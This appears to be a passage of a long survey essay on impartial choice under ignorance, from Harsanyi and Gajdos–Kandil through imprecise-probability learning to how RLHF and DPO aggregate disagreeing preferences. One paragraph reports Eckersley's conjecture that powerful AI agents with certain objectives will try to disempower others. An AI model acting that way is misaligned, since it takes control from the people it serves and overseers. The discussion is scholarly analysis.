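The table shows how cautious an observer with a given θ is about policy A. The middle column lists the probabilities that the observer considers for being the tenth person.

| θ | Chance of being the tenth person | Value of policy A | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.81 | A |
| 0.2 | 8% to 28% | 0.65 | A |
| 0.4 | 6% to 46% | 0.49 | B |
| 0.7 | 3% to 73% | 0.24 | B |
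| 1 | 0% to 100% | 0 | B |

So θ measures how far the observer departs from equal probabilities out of caution. At the threshold of 0.38, the highest chance of being the tenth person is about 44 percent, which gives policy A an expected utility of 0.5, the same as B.

When θ is 1, the observer regards not knowing who they will be as no better than being the worst-off person for certain. Gajdos and Kandil find this implausible. Such an observer would also choose a policy that gave all ten people a utility of 0.01 over policy A. Anyone whose θ is below about 0.988 would prefer policy A.

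Even moderate values of θ give one person a lot of weight in a large group. Suppose policy A gives 0.9 to everyone but one person. As the group grows, the average under A approaches 0.9, but if θ is 0.5, the threshold for choosing B never rises above 0.45. The observer would therefore choose B even if A were much better for a billion people and worse for one. The observer could use a smaller θ for larger groups, but the theorem doesn't determine how much smaller.

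A fixed θ also cannot represent Rawls's view that caution is appropriate when the worst outcome is intolerable, because the observer applies the same θ whether a utility of 0 stands for slavery or for a slightly smaller house.

Gajdos and Kandil favour a value strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Two equally ignorant and equally impartial observers whose values are 0.3 and 0.4 could still disagree about A and B. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar problem for versions of Harsanyi's argument in which observers have their own probabilities of being each person. Those versions produce as many social welfare functions as there are possible observers.

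Lerner's planner can ignore this disagreement. Any mixture of the minimum and the average meets Sen's conditions for group welfare, so equal division is best for every θ under the theorem's other assumptions.

### Putting utilities on the same scale

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the equal weights in Harsanyi's average are meaningless without a common unit of utility, because multiplying Ann's utility function by 3 would triple her influence.

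Gajdos and Kandil's equal-ranges axiom deals with this by fixing the scale. It replaces Ann's utility for an outcome x with

(U(x) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)).

Multiplying U by 3 now has no effect, because it triples both the numerator and the denominator. Peitler and Schlag derived the same normalization from different axioms.

Normalized utilities depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose Ann wants a park and Bob wants a library, and each gets 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The two options tie. Now suppose the list also includes a landfill, which Bob likes as little as the park. Ann likes it least, and is indifferent between the library and an even chance of the park or the landfill. Her utility for the library rises to 0.5, so the library has an average of 0.75 and a minimum of 0.5, while the park still has an average of 0.5 and a minimum of 0. Adding an option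 that neither person wants has made the library win for every θ.

Equal ranges may also be unfair to people who can't reach the same level of well-being. Gajdos and Kandil consider two people who are identical except that one has a disability. If the best life open to the disabled person is only half as good as the best life open to the other, normalization counts both lives as 1 and hides the disadvantage.

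They reply that the list of outcomes should include one in which the first person isn't disabled. Both people then have the same range, and the best life actually open to the disabled person counts as 0.5. The axiom requires only that both could reach the top in some outcome on the list, not that they will. This works if we can describe the missing outcome, such as a cure. It is harder to apply to someone with a gloomy temperament, because we would have to decide whether a sunnier version of them is still the same person with the same preferences. Friedman's hundred "pleasure machines" raise the opposite problem. Normalizing sets each machine's best outcome to 1, the same as everyone else's, so their greater capacity for pleasure gives them no extra claim.

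Gajdos and Kandil first say that the axiom expresses a kind of impartiality and has a strong ethical meaning, but later they call it strictly epistemic and say that we shouldn't interpret it in terms of impartiality. The earlier description seems more accurate, since the axiom determines how much each person's preferences count.

Rawls argued that this way of comparing people, which sets everyone's highest and lowest utilities equal, requires arbitrary moral assumptions, and Harsanyi agreed. Harsanyi instead assumed that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if you had my biology and life history, you would have my utility function. Comparing my utility with yours then means comparing how well off one person would be in two sets of circumstances. This allows people to have different ranges of utility, but it requires knowing far more about them than their choices between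 gambles.

Sen and Weymark also questioned whether these utility functions measure well-being at all. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has a utility function on which the first $500 adds more than the second. This might mean that the first $500 does them more good, or only that they dislike gambling. Harsanyi replied that people's choices between gambles reveal how much they care about the prizes. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi takes this to show that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as $5.

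Mongin and Pivato think critics often overstate their objection. The axioms don't guarantee that the functions measure well-being, but the functions may still measure it. Normalization doesn't settle whether they do, and Gajdos and Kandil accept that the objection applies to their own result.

### A coin toss for an indivisible good

Any observer whose θ is above zero gives up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with a third option in the same proportions. So if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between the two.

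Diamond's example of the indivisible good tests this axiom. Suppose the good is worth 1 to either Ann or Bob. If we give it to either one, the minimum is 0 and the average is ½, so the value is (1 − θ)/2. If we toss a coin, each has an expected utility of ½, so the minimum and the average are both ½, and so is the value. The observer is therefore indifferent between giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob, but prefers the coin toss whenever θ is above zero.

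An observer with a θ of 0.4 would prefer the toss, which gives Bob a fair chance, even if holding it carried up to a 40 percent chance of destroying the good.

Harsanyi's deeper reply to Diamond, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, is that a lottery has already taken place. For the impartial observer, chance decided who would be Ann and who would be Bob, so giving the good to Ann is already fair. This reply works if each identity has a known probability of one half. But Gajdos and Kandil's observer doesn't know the chance of being Ann. If Ann gets the good, the observer's chance of getting it could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas tossing a coin makes it exactly one half. The observer prefers the toss for the same reason people in Ellsberg's puzzle prefer to bet on the colour whose probability they know.

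This answer depends on keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, model all of a chooser's ignorance as a single list of possibilities. For Diamond's example, the list has four entries: being Ann or Bob, with the coin landing heads or tails. The chooser receives the good in two of the four entries whether it simply goes to Ann (being Ann with heads or with tails) or the coin decides (being Ann with heads or Bob with tails). A self-interested chooser who treats the entries alike therefore has no reason to prefer the toss. De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that an argument of this kind can support maximizing the average or the minimum, but not maximizing the lowest expected utility, the rule that favours the toss. They suggest that the result could count against such rules or in favour of a richer description of ignorance.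 Gajdos and Kandil's model has a richer description of this kind, because it gives known probabilities to the coin but not to the identities.

Using expected utilities also has an unwelcome consequence for policy A if a fair lottery decides which of the ten people gets 0. Everyone then has an expected utility of 0.81, so the minimum and the average are both 0.81, and the observer prefers A to B for every θ, including 1, even though one person still ends up with nothing. A follower of Rawls who cares how badly off that person will be has little reason to change their mind about A just because a lottery chose who gets 0.

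Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, discuss a version of this objection by the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Suppose Ann and Bob could instead each have a compromise good that they value as much as an even chance of getting the original good. Gajdos and Kandil's formula gives both the compromise and the coin toss a value of ½, although the toss always leaves one person with nothing.

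Grant and colleagues study a rule that first finds, for each final outcome, the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. One version averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. An outcome in which one person has 1 and the other has 0 has a value of ¼, while the compromise has a value of ½. This solves Fleurbaey's problem but does not reproduce Diamond's preference for the toss, because the toss and the direct gift to Ann both have a value of ¼.

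Mongin and Pivato show that this conflict is hard to avoid. An observer who is indifferent between Ann and Bob having the good will find the toss and the direct gift equally good however the coin lands. If the observer also accepts that options that are equally good in every possible case are equally good overall, they can't prefer the toss. Someone who wants fair chances will need a different rule from someone who wants fair results.

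### When people disagree about the world

Gajdos and Kandil assume that everyone agrees on the probability of each policy's possible results. If people disagree about these probabilities, even unanimous support for an option can be a poor guide.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 51 percent chance of rain, and Bob thinks there is a 49 percent chance. They are offered a bet. If it rains, Ann gains 100 units of utility and Bob loses 101. If it stays dry, Bob gains 100 and Ann loses 101. Each expects to gain about 1.5, so both want the bet, but total utility falls by 1 whatever the weather. Mongin and Pivato call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A planner who forms a single view about the weather and adds the two utilities with equal weight must reject the bet, even though both people want it.

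Eric Danan and colleagues found in earlier work that vaguer beliefs can help. If each person has a set of probabilities and accepts an option only when it is at least as good under all of them, a planner can respect unanimous preferences and give everyone some weight, as long as the sets overlap.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty*, shows that overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, a person accepts f over g if, for every probability distribution p,

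(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

The number c(p) is zero for the distributions the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones, so an implausible distribution blocks f only if it counts heavily against f. Nakamura assumes that the planner's preferences have the same form and that, for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. A planner who respects every unanimous preference must then ignore somebody completely, unless some distribution is among the most plausible for everyone.

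Suppose Ann finds a 50 percent chance of rain most plausible and Bob finds 51 percent most plausible. The planner then has to give one of them a weight of zero, even if neither rules out the other's figure. When the stakes are small, the penalty c(p) on less plausible distributions outweighs any loss under them, so people judge small bets almost entirely by the distributions they find most plausible. Ann and Bob may therefore both accept a small bet for opposite reasons.

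This problem arises because an observer who follows the acceptance principle has to rank policies as Ann would when imagining being Ann, and Ann's ranking depends on her beliefs about the world as well as on what she wants. Ignorance about identity doesn't cause it, because the observer can be ignorant of who they are while everyone agrees about the weather. Danan and colleagues avoided the conflict by requiring the planner to respect unanimity only when people agree about which outcomes are better. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable restriction of this kind would work when beliefs come in degrees of plausibility.

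## Learning, asking and acting when several options remain

Lerner's planner divides the money once and learns nothing more about the people who receive it. An assistant that serves the same two teams every day keeps receiving evidence about which team is which, but it can't use most of that evidence if it starts with the set of all probabilities.

### Belief inertia

Suppose the planner in the $100 example receives a signal about which person has the utility function x, and such signals are right 80 percent of the time. Let p be the probability that the first person has x. If the signal points to the first person, Bayes' rule changes p to

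0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1−p)).

A planner with a set of probabilities applies this rule to each of them. A probability of 0.2 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.8. But 0 stays 0, 1 stays 1, and every number in between is the new value of some old probability, so the set still runs from 0 to 1. Even ten signals that all point to the first person don't narrow the set, because a probability that started at about one in a million rises only to one half. Only a signal that could not be wrong would narrow it.

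Philosophers call this belief inertia. Stewart quotes the statistician Larry Wasserman, who liked using the set of all probabilities to represent ignorance but complained in 1993 that "a vacuous prior gives a vacuous posterior, no matter how much data we obtain". A prior is a belief before the evidence, and a posterior is a belief after it. Either is vacuous if it allows every probability.

Stewart replies that belief inertia is no problem for a hypothetical choice made in ignorance, because the chooser isn't trying to learn. This is a good reply if the choice is a thought experiment about fairness. But the assistant with the shared login does need to learn, and belief inertia would keep it treating the two teams as indistinguishable even after a year of requests.

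The philosopher James Joyce accepts belief inertia in some cases. He argues that if you know nothing about a coin's bias, you also know nothing about how your opinion should change as you see how it lands. But the planner in the example knows exactly how reliable the signals are and still can't learn. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem is far more common than Joyce thought. If your set must include every probability that your evidence doesn't exclude, you will be completely undecided about almost everything that your evidence doesn't logically settle.

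### Starting from a smaller set

A planner who rules out the most extreme probabilities can learn. Suppose p starts between 0.1 and 0.9, and the planner receives two signals with independent errors, both pointing to the first person. Each signal multiplies the odds that the first person has x by four, so the lowest odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9.

| Evidence | Range of p | E-admissible shares for the first person | Γ-maximin share |
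|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 to 0.90 | $0.31 to $99.69 | $50 |
| One signal | 0.31 to 0.97 | $0.75 to $99.74 | $50 |
| Two agreeing signals | 0.64 to 0.99 | $98.85 to $99.75 | $98.85 |

After the first signal, the range of probabilities still includes one half, so equal division is still the Γ-maximin choice. After the second, every probability in the range favours the first person, so equal division is no longer best under any of them, and Γ-maximin gives the first person about $99. If both signals were wrong, this division produces a total utility of only about 11.

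The number of signals needed depends on the range's lower limit. If p is between 0.01 and 0.99, four agreeing signals move the whole range above 0.5. It takes five if the lower limit is 0.001, and ten if it is 0.000001. The planner can therefore start very close to complete ignorance and still learn fairly quickly, but the evidence does not determine how close it should start.

### Near-ignorance and hidden types

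Walley proposed near-ignorance, a solution that looks less arbitrary. A planner can be completely undecided about the next case and still have some opinions about how the cases are related.

Suppose a planner divides $100 between a new pair of people every day. One of them has x and the other has √x, and each evening the planner finds out whether the person who arrived first had x. In Walley's best-known model, if this was true on k of the first n days, the probability that it will be true tomorrow ranges from

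k/(n+s) to (k+s)/(n+s).

The number s is the weight given to the planner's starting opinions, counted in days. If s is 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any evidence, 0.67 to 0.83 after eight days out of ten, and 0.78 to 0.80 after 80 out of 100.

The model works because every prior in the set has the same limited weight. Vallinder proves that ruling out extreme starting probabilities isn't enough for this kind of learning. Suppose the planner requires only that tomorrow's probability start between 0.1 and 0.9. The set may then include a prior equivalent to having already seen a million pairs, with the first person having x in 89 percent of them. A thousand days of contrary evidence will barely change it. Priors like this keep the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9 in the planner's range however much evidence comes in. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of the two numbers that define such a prior,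 but this restricts only where the prior starts, and the planner has to limit the prior's weight to make learning possible.

A single probability distribution can also prevent learning. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's observation about someone who considers every possible sequence of coin tosses equally likely. This person treats the tosses as independent, so even after a thousand heads in a row, they still give another head a probability of one half. Similarly, a planner who considers every assignment of functions to the daily pairs equally likely can't learn about later pairs from earlier ones. Bradley argues that sets of priors like Walley's avoid belief inertia, and says the speed of learning is arguably a matter of taste.

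Walley's model assumes that the planner finds out for certain who had which utility function, but a system that sorts people into user types observes only what they choose or say, and it can misread them. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that if every type of person could produce every observation, however rarely, a system that starts from near-ignorance will keep a probability range of 0 to 1 for the next person's type, regardless of how much data it collects.

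The set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the first arrival always has x. A single contrary evening report refutes that hypothesis if the reports are perfect, but if 1 percent of them are wrong, the contrary reports might all be errors. Two contrary reports in ten days make the hypothesis unlikely by most standards, but it remains almost certain under a prior that started close enough to certainty.

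Piatti and colleagues illustrate this with a medical test. Someone estimating how common a disease is can usually ignore a tiny error rate if they have a single prior, but if they have a near-ignorant set of priors, any error rate above zero prevents them from learning at all. Predicting test results instead of the disease doesn't help if the model accounts for the errors.

They suggest excluding priors that are too close to certainty. In their preliminary experiments, this made learning possible again. The required distance from certainty can be tiny, but they know of no principle for choosing it. In practice, people who use Walley's model usually assume their observations are perfect. This assumption is almost never true, but it has often produced useful results.

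### Changing how the planner updates

Levi's solution lets the planner replace the whole set of probabilities instead of updating each one separately. According to Stewart, Levi distinguishes someone's probabilities from their confirmational commitment, a rule for which set of probabilities to adopt given each body of evidence. People can have good reason to revise this commitment, including when they are ignorant. A planner who starts with every probability could therefore adopt a narrower set later. This removes the obstacle to learning, but the planner still needs a reason to choose one narrower set over another.

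Another proposal is to discard any probability distribution under which the evidence was too unlikely. Vallinder points out that the results can then depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the planner starts with every value of p from 0 to 1 and discards those that gave the latest signal a chance of 30 percent or less. If one signal points to the first person and the next to the second, p ends up between about 0.17 and 0.56. If the order is reversed, p ends up between about 0.44 and 0.83. With a threshold of 50 percent, two conflicting signals eliminate every value of p.

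A planner can also avoid the problem by choosing a response before the signal arrives. Suppose the planner decides to give $99.57 to whichever person the signal points to and the remaining 43 cents to the other. The signal is right 80 percent of the time under either matching, so expected welfare is about 82.26 whatever p is. This is the best plan by Γ-maximin, even for a completely ignorant planner, and much better than the 57.07 that equal division guarantees.

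Before the signal arrives, a completely ignorant planner expects to do better by following it. But if the planner then updates on the signal and applies Γ-maximin again, they will divide the money equally, because the signal might be wrong. Designers who know how reliable a system's evidence is could avoid this by having the system follow the plan made before the evidence arrived. The system would then act on the evidence without first narrowing its set of probabilities.

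### What an answer is worth

Instead of waiting for signals, the planner could ask people about their preferences. If the planner learns for certain who has which function, total utility rises from 57.07 to 100.25. The planner could spend up to $43.18 of the $100 on finding this out and still do at least as well as with an even split.

| Utility functions | Total utility with an even split | Total utility if the planner knows who is who | Most the planner should pay to find out |
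|---|---|---|---|
| x and √x | 57.07 | 100.25 | $43.18 |
| 2√x and √x | 21.21 | 22.36 | $10.00 |
| x and 20√x | 191.42 | 200.00 | $8.39 |

The value of asking who has which function depends on the functions' scales, which Lerner's planner didn't need to know. Someone who doesn't know whether the second function is √x or 20√x can't tell whether finding out who has it is worth $20.

An unreliable answer can even leave the planner more uncertain. Suppose p is exactly one half, and someone tells the planner in a note that the first person has x. The writer may be honest or lying, and the planner has no idea how likely each is. After reading the note, the planner's probability that the first person has x equals the probability that the writer is honest, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The planner would be just as uncertain if the writer had named the second person. Before the note, E-admissibility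 permitted only the even split, but now it permits any share from $0.25 to $99.75.

This widening is called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle by Roger White, in which someone sees how a fair coin landed but doesn't know what the markings on its sides mean. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, roughly, new information has positive expected value for people with a single probability distribution. Dilation undermines this result for people with sets of probabilities, so it is worth checking how reliable a source is before relying on its answers.

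### Exaggeration and equal budgets

Asking gives people the incentive to exaggerate that Page warned about. Each would rather be identified as the person with x, and if both claim to be that person, the planner learns nothing. The same incentive can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings.

A scoring rule can reward honesty by paying forecasters according to their forecast and what then happens, so that they expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) extends this idea to forecasters whose beliefs are sets of probabilities, such as a chance of rain between 50 and 70 percent. These forecasters may not be able to tell which report is best for them without knowing how the decision-maker will resolve the vagueness, but they can manipulate the result if they know the exact method. The paper proposes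 that the decision-maker reveal only the probability of using each method.

Scoring rules need an outcome to check a forecast against, such as whether it rained. No outcome can check a person's claim to have the utility function x. But a system dividing computing time could ask teams how many hours their jobs will take and compare their answers with the actual times. This would give it some honestly reported evidence about which team is which, though not about how much each team's results are worth.

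Alternatively, the system could give everyone an equal budget to spend as they choose. If there is only money to divide, this is the same as an even split, but it becomes more useful when people want different things. Suppose two teams share 100 daytime hours and 100 night-time hours of computing. One gets a utility of 3 from each daytime hour and 1 from each night-time hour, and the other has the opposite preferences. If they split both kinds of hours evenly, each gets a utility of 200. If each has 100 tokens and every hour costs one token, each can buy all the hours it prefers and get 300, and the system doesn't need to know which team prefers which hours.

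Letting people save their budgets also helps when a job needs a minimum number of hours in one week. Suppose two teams share 100 hours a week, and each has a 60-hour job that must be started and finished in the same week. If each team gets 50 hours a week, neither can ever finish its job. If each gets 100 hours to spend over two weeks, one can use 60 hours in the first week and the other 60 in the second.

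Nobody can get a larger budget by exaggerating their needs, although people in a small group might shift prices in their favor by hiding what they want. Equal budgets ignore differences in how much people benefit, so in the $100 example they do no better than the even split. A utilitarian will regard this as a loss, but may accept it if the alternative is to rely on answers that nobody can trust.

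### When several options remain

A planner that can't find out more may still have several admissible options. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists some responses for an AI system: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better one, or do research that might settle the question. Eckersley considers none of them ideal.

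In the $100 example, a system that treats all E-admissible divisions as equally good could choose the first one on its list every time, which might always give Ann $99.75. Choosing at random between the two lopsided splits would give Ann and Bob equal chances, but averaging the amounts is better, which here means dividing the money equally.

Doing nothing wastes the money if the decision is final, but postponing part of the decision may do little harm. Suppose the functions are 2√x and √x. The best division gives one person $80 and the other $20, so the planner can give each person $20 immediately and keep the remaining $60 until it is clear who should get it. Postponing works less well with x and √x, because the planner can safely give each person only 25 cents.

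Eckersley also suggests a rule for when to ask. If one action is more likely to be best than any other by some margin, the system takes it. Otherwise, it asks for supervision. The rule is simple but ignores how much is at stake. Knowing whose preferences are whose is worth up to $43.18 in one version of the example and only $10 in another, even if the probabilities are the same. A system should ask more readily when a mistake would be worse.

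### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

These suggestions are part of Eckersley's broader argument that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should not have a single definite objective. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. These theorems show that no consistent ranking of outcomes can satisfy several plausible principles at once, because together the principles rank outcomes in a circle. For example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

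Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve this problem if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley proposes two alternatives. The first lets the system judge two outcomes incomparable. At least two pairs of outcomes in the circle must then be incomparable, because if only one were, the other comparisons would imply a ranking for it. For instance, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

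In the second, the system assigns probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the links' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. In a circle of n links, some link must therefore have a probability of at least 1/n of being broken. In a circle of three, some principle has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

The argument concerns uncertainty about what is better, whereas Lerner's planner already has a welfare function and is uncertain about who has which preferences. Honest answers from people about their preferences could remove the planner's uncertainty, but they wouldn't make a circle of principles consistent.

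Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten many different goals. The paper proves neither conjecture, and the second depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty. If an AI system averages over its possible objectives, as Lerner's planner averages over utility functions, it will pursue the average as single-mindedly as any other objective. Uncertainty will make the system more cautious only if its decision rule makes it ask, wait or leave options open when it is uncertain.

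### Ignorance in universal agents

Sets of probabilities also appear in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its environment that a broad class of programs can express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what happens next can add up to less than 1. Researchers commonly interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

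*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating missing probability as ignorance instead. Suppose an action has a 50 percent chance of a reward of 10 and a 30 percent chance of a reward of 2, and the other 20 percent is missing. If rewards can be anything from 0 to 10, the expected reward is between 5.6 and 7.6, depending on what we assume about the missing part. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that judges each action by its lowest possible expected reward, as Γ-maximin does. Gajdos and Kandil's observer makes the same calculation when θ is 0.2, since only a fixed part of the probability goes to the worst case.

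When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations lead to the same choices, because being certain of no further reward is as bad as death. They differ if the lowest possible reward is 1. The missing 20 percent then adds at least 0.2 to the expected reward if it represents ignorance, but nothing if it represents death.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to many other utility functions, so that the agent need not pursue a reward signal. They show that, under certain conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below ever more closely, which isn't always possible if the missing probability represents death. This mathematical advantage doesn't make it reasonable to assume the worst, and they acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify doing so. They suggest that it might be better to rescale the remaining probabilities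 so that they add up to 1, which would make the expected reward in the example 7.

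## What anonymous preference data can reveal

A company that trains one language model for all its users needs to know what utility functions they have and how many people have each, but not who has which. Usually it has only anonymous preference data, which is not enough to work out the functions and how common each one is.

### How language models learn from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Developers then turn to comparisons, because qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in one correct answer, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They collect many comparisons, fit a reward function to them, and adjust the model to give answers with higher rewards while keeping it close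 to its earlier behaviour. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers usually connect rewards to judgments with the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the choice model described at the start, applied to two options with β set to 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Conversely, if someone chooses A with probability p, their reward for A minus their reward for B is ln(p/(1−p)).

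The developer looks for the reward function that makes the observed judgments most probable. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities.

A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't use a separate reward function. In RLHF, the higher an answer's reward, the more its probability increases from the starting model to the best model. DPO therefore calculates each answer's reward from the change in its probability, and trains the language model so that these rewards fit the judgments.

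Both methods assume that everybody has the same reward function, and treat disagreement as noise.

### Opposite populations with the same data

Suppose 40 percent of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.95, and the other 60 percent prefer it with probability 0.2. The first group has a reward difference of 2.944 in favour of answer 1, and the second has a difference of 1.386 in favour of answer 2. Then

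pooled rate for answer 1 = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5

average reward difference = 0.4 × 2.944 − 0.6 × 1.386 ≈ 0.35.

Answer 1 has the higher average reward. Swapping the two answers gives a second population, in which 40 percent of people prefer answer 2 with probability 0.95 and the rest prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is still 50 percent, but answer 2 has the higher average reward. If each person gives one anonymous judgment, nobody can tell the two populations apart, however many people take part.

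This happens because σ flattens out. Doubling a reward difference from 3 to 6 raises the probability only from 95.3 to 99.8 percent, so a pooled rate barely reflects how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. Suppose 70 percent of people slightly prefer an answer, with a reward difference of 1, and the other 30 percent strongly oppose it. If the opponents' difference is 3, the average difference is −0.2, but the pooled rate is 53 percent in favour. If the opponents' difference is 100, the average falls to −29.3 but the pooled rate falls only to 51 percent, so standard training chooses the answer in both cases.

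The company knows less than Lerner's argument assumes, because it doesn't know which list of utility functions is correct. Averaging over the possible matchings of people to utility functions doesn't help when everyone receives the same answer.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. They take the average reward over people as the goal, rather than, say, the reward of the worst-off group. No algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from pairwise judgments without some information about who made them. This holds for any continuous model of how people choose, not just Bradley–Terry.

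One proof works by diluting a population with indifferent people. Suppose everyone has a reward difference of 1 in favour of answer 1, so the pooled rate is 73 percent. If we replace 99 percent of them with people who don't care, and give the remaining 1 percent a difference of 100, the average difference is still 1, but the pooled rate falls to 50.5 percent. We can repeat this until the judgments look almost exactly like coin tosses. The same is true if we start with a population that favours answer 2, so no fixed number of judgments is enough to identify the better answer in every case.

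Comparisons between similar answers are more informative about the average, because σ is almost a straight line near zero. If every reward difference in the 40/60 example were a tenth as large, the original population would choose answer 1 about 50.8 percent of the time and the swapped population 49.2 percent. A developer could use this if preferences between similar answers reliably predicted preferences between very different ones. That would be true, for instance, if each person's reward were a weighted sum of known features such as length and politeness. But even for a single pair of answers, it takes more than 10,000 judgments to distinguish 50.8 percent from 50 percent with much confidence.

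### What standard training computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer drawn from the dataset. This ranking can't be relied on to match a ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count.

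The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting reward function predicts an overall win rate for each answer that matches the one in the data. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward agree if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution, under a mild further condition. The two can disagree when one answer matters far more to a minority than the others do. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the pooled judgments makes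 the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them.

Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common user types who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because two of the three types usually prefer them to long ones and two usually prefer them to short ones.

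Another problem is that the ranking depends on which answers the developer chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types and three answers:

| | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward, and it narrowly beats answer 1, with 50.2 percent of the judgments. But answer 1 does better against answer 3, winning 57.5 percent of the time compared with 52.0 percent for answer 2. Answer 1's overall record therefore improves as answer 3 appears more often as an opponent. If answers 1 and 2 appear equally often, raising answer 3's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 percent puts answer 1 first. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions doesn't correct the ranking.

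*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains where this dependence comes from. When no single reward function fits all the win rates, Bradley–Terry training finds a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs people compared more often. No single function fits the example above. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that answer 1 beats answer 3 should equal the odds that 1 beats 2 multiplied by the odds that 2 beats 3. In the example, the odds that 1 beats 3 are about 1.35, but the product is 1.08. Pooled data can therefore show that the assumption of a single reward function is wrong, even though they don't show what people want.

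To see how often sampling affects rankings, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the Borda counts. Changing how often each option appeared changed the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting 23 percent of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change it. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but with uniform sampling the next most negative option had the highest Borda count, although every political group ranked it second or third. These results come from estimated rewards rather than trained models, but the differences between the groups come from real responses.

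Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign of hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness judgments and 0.77 in the harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution also made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get such responses. With one version of the method, it preferred them 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for standard training. The method doesn't get around the impossibility result, because it relies on assumptions about the form of the distributions. In the 40/60 example,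 both populations would still produce the same data.

### The sign estimator

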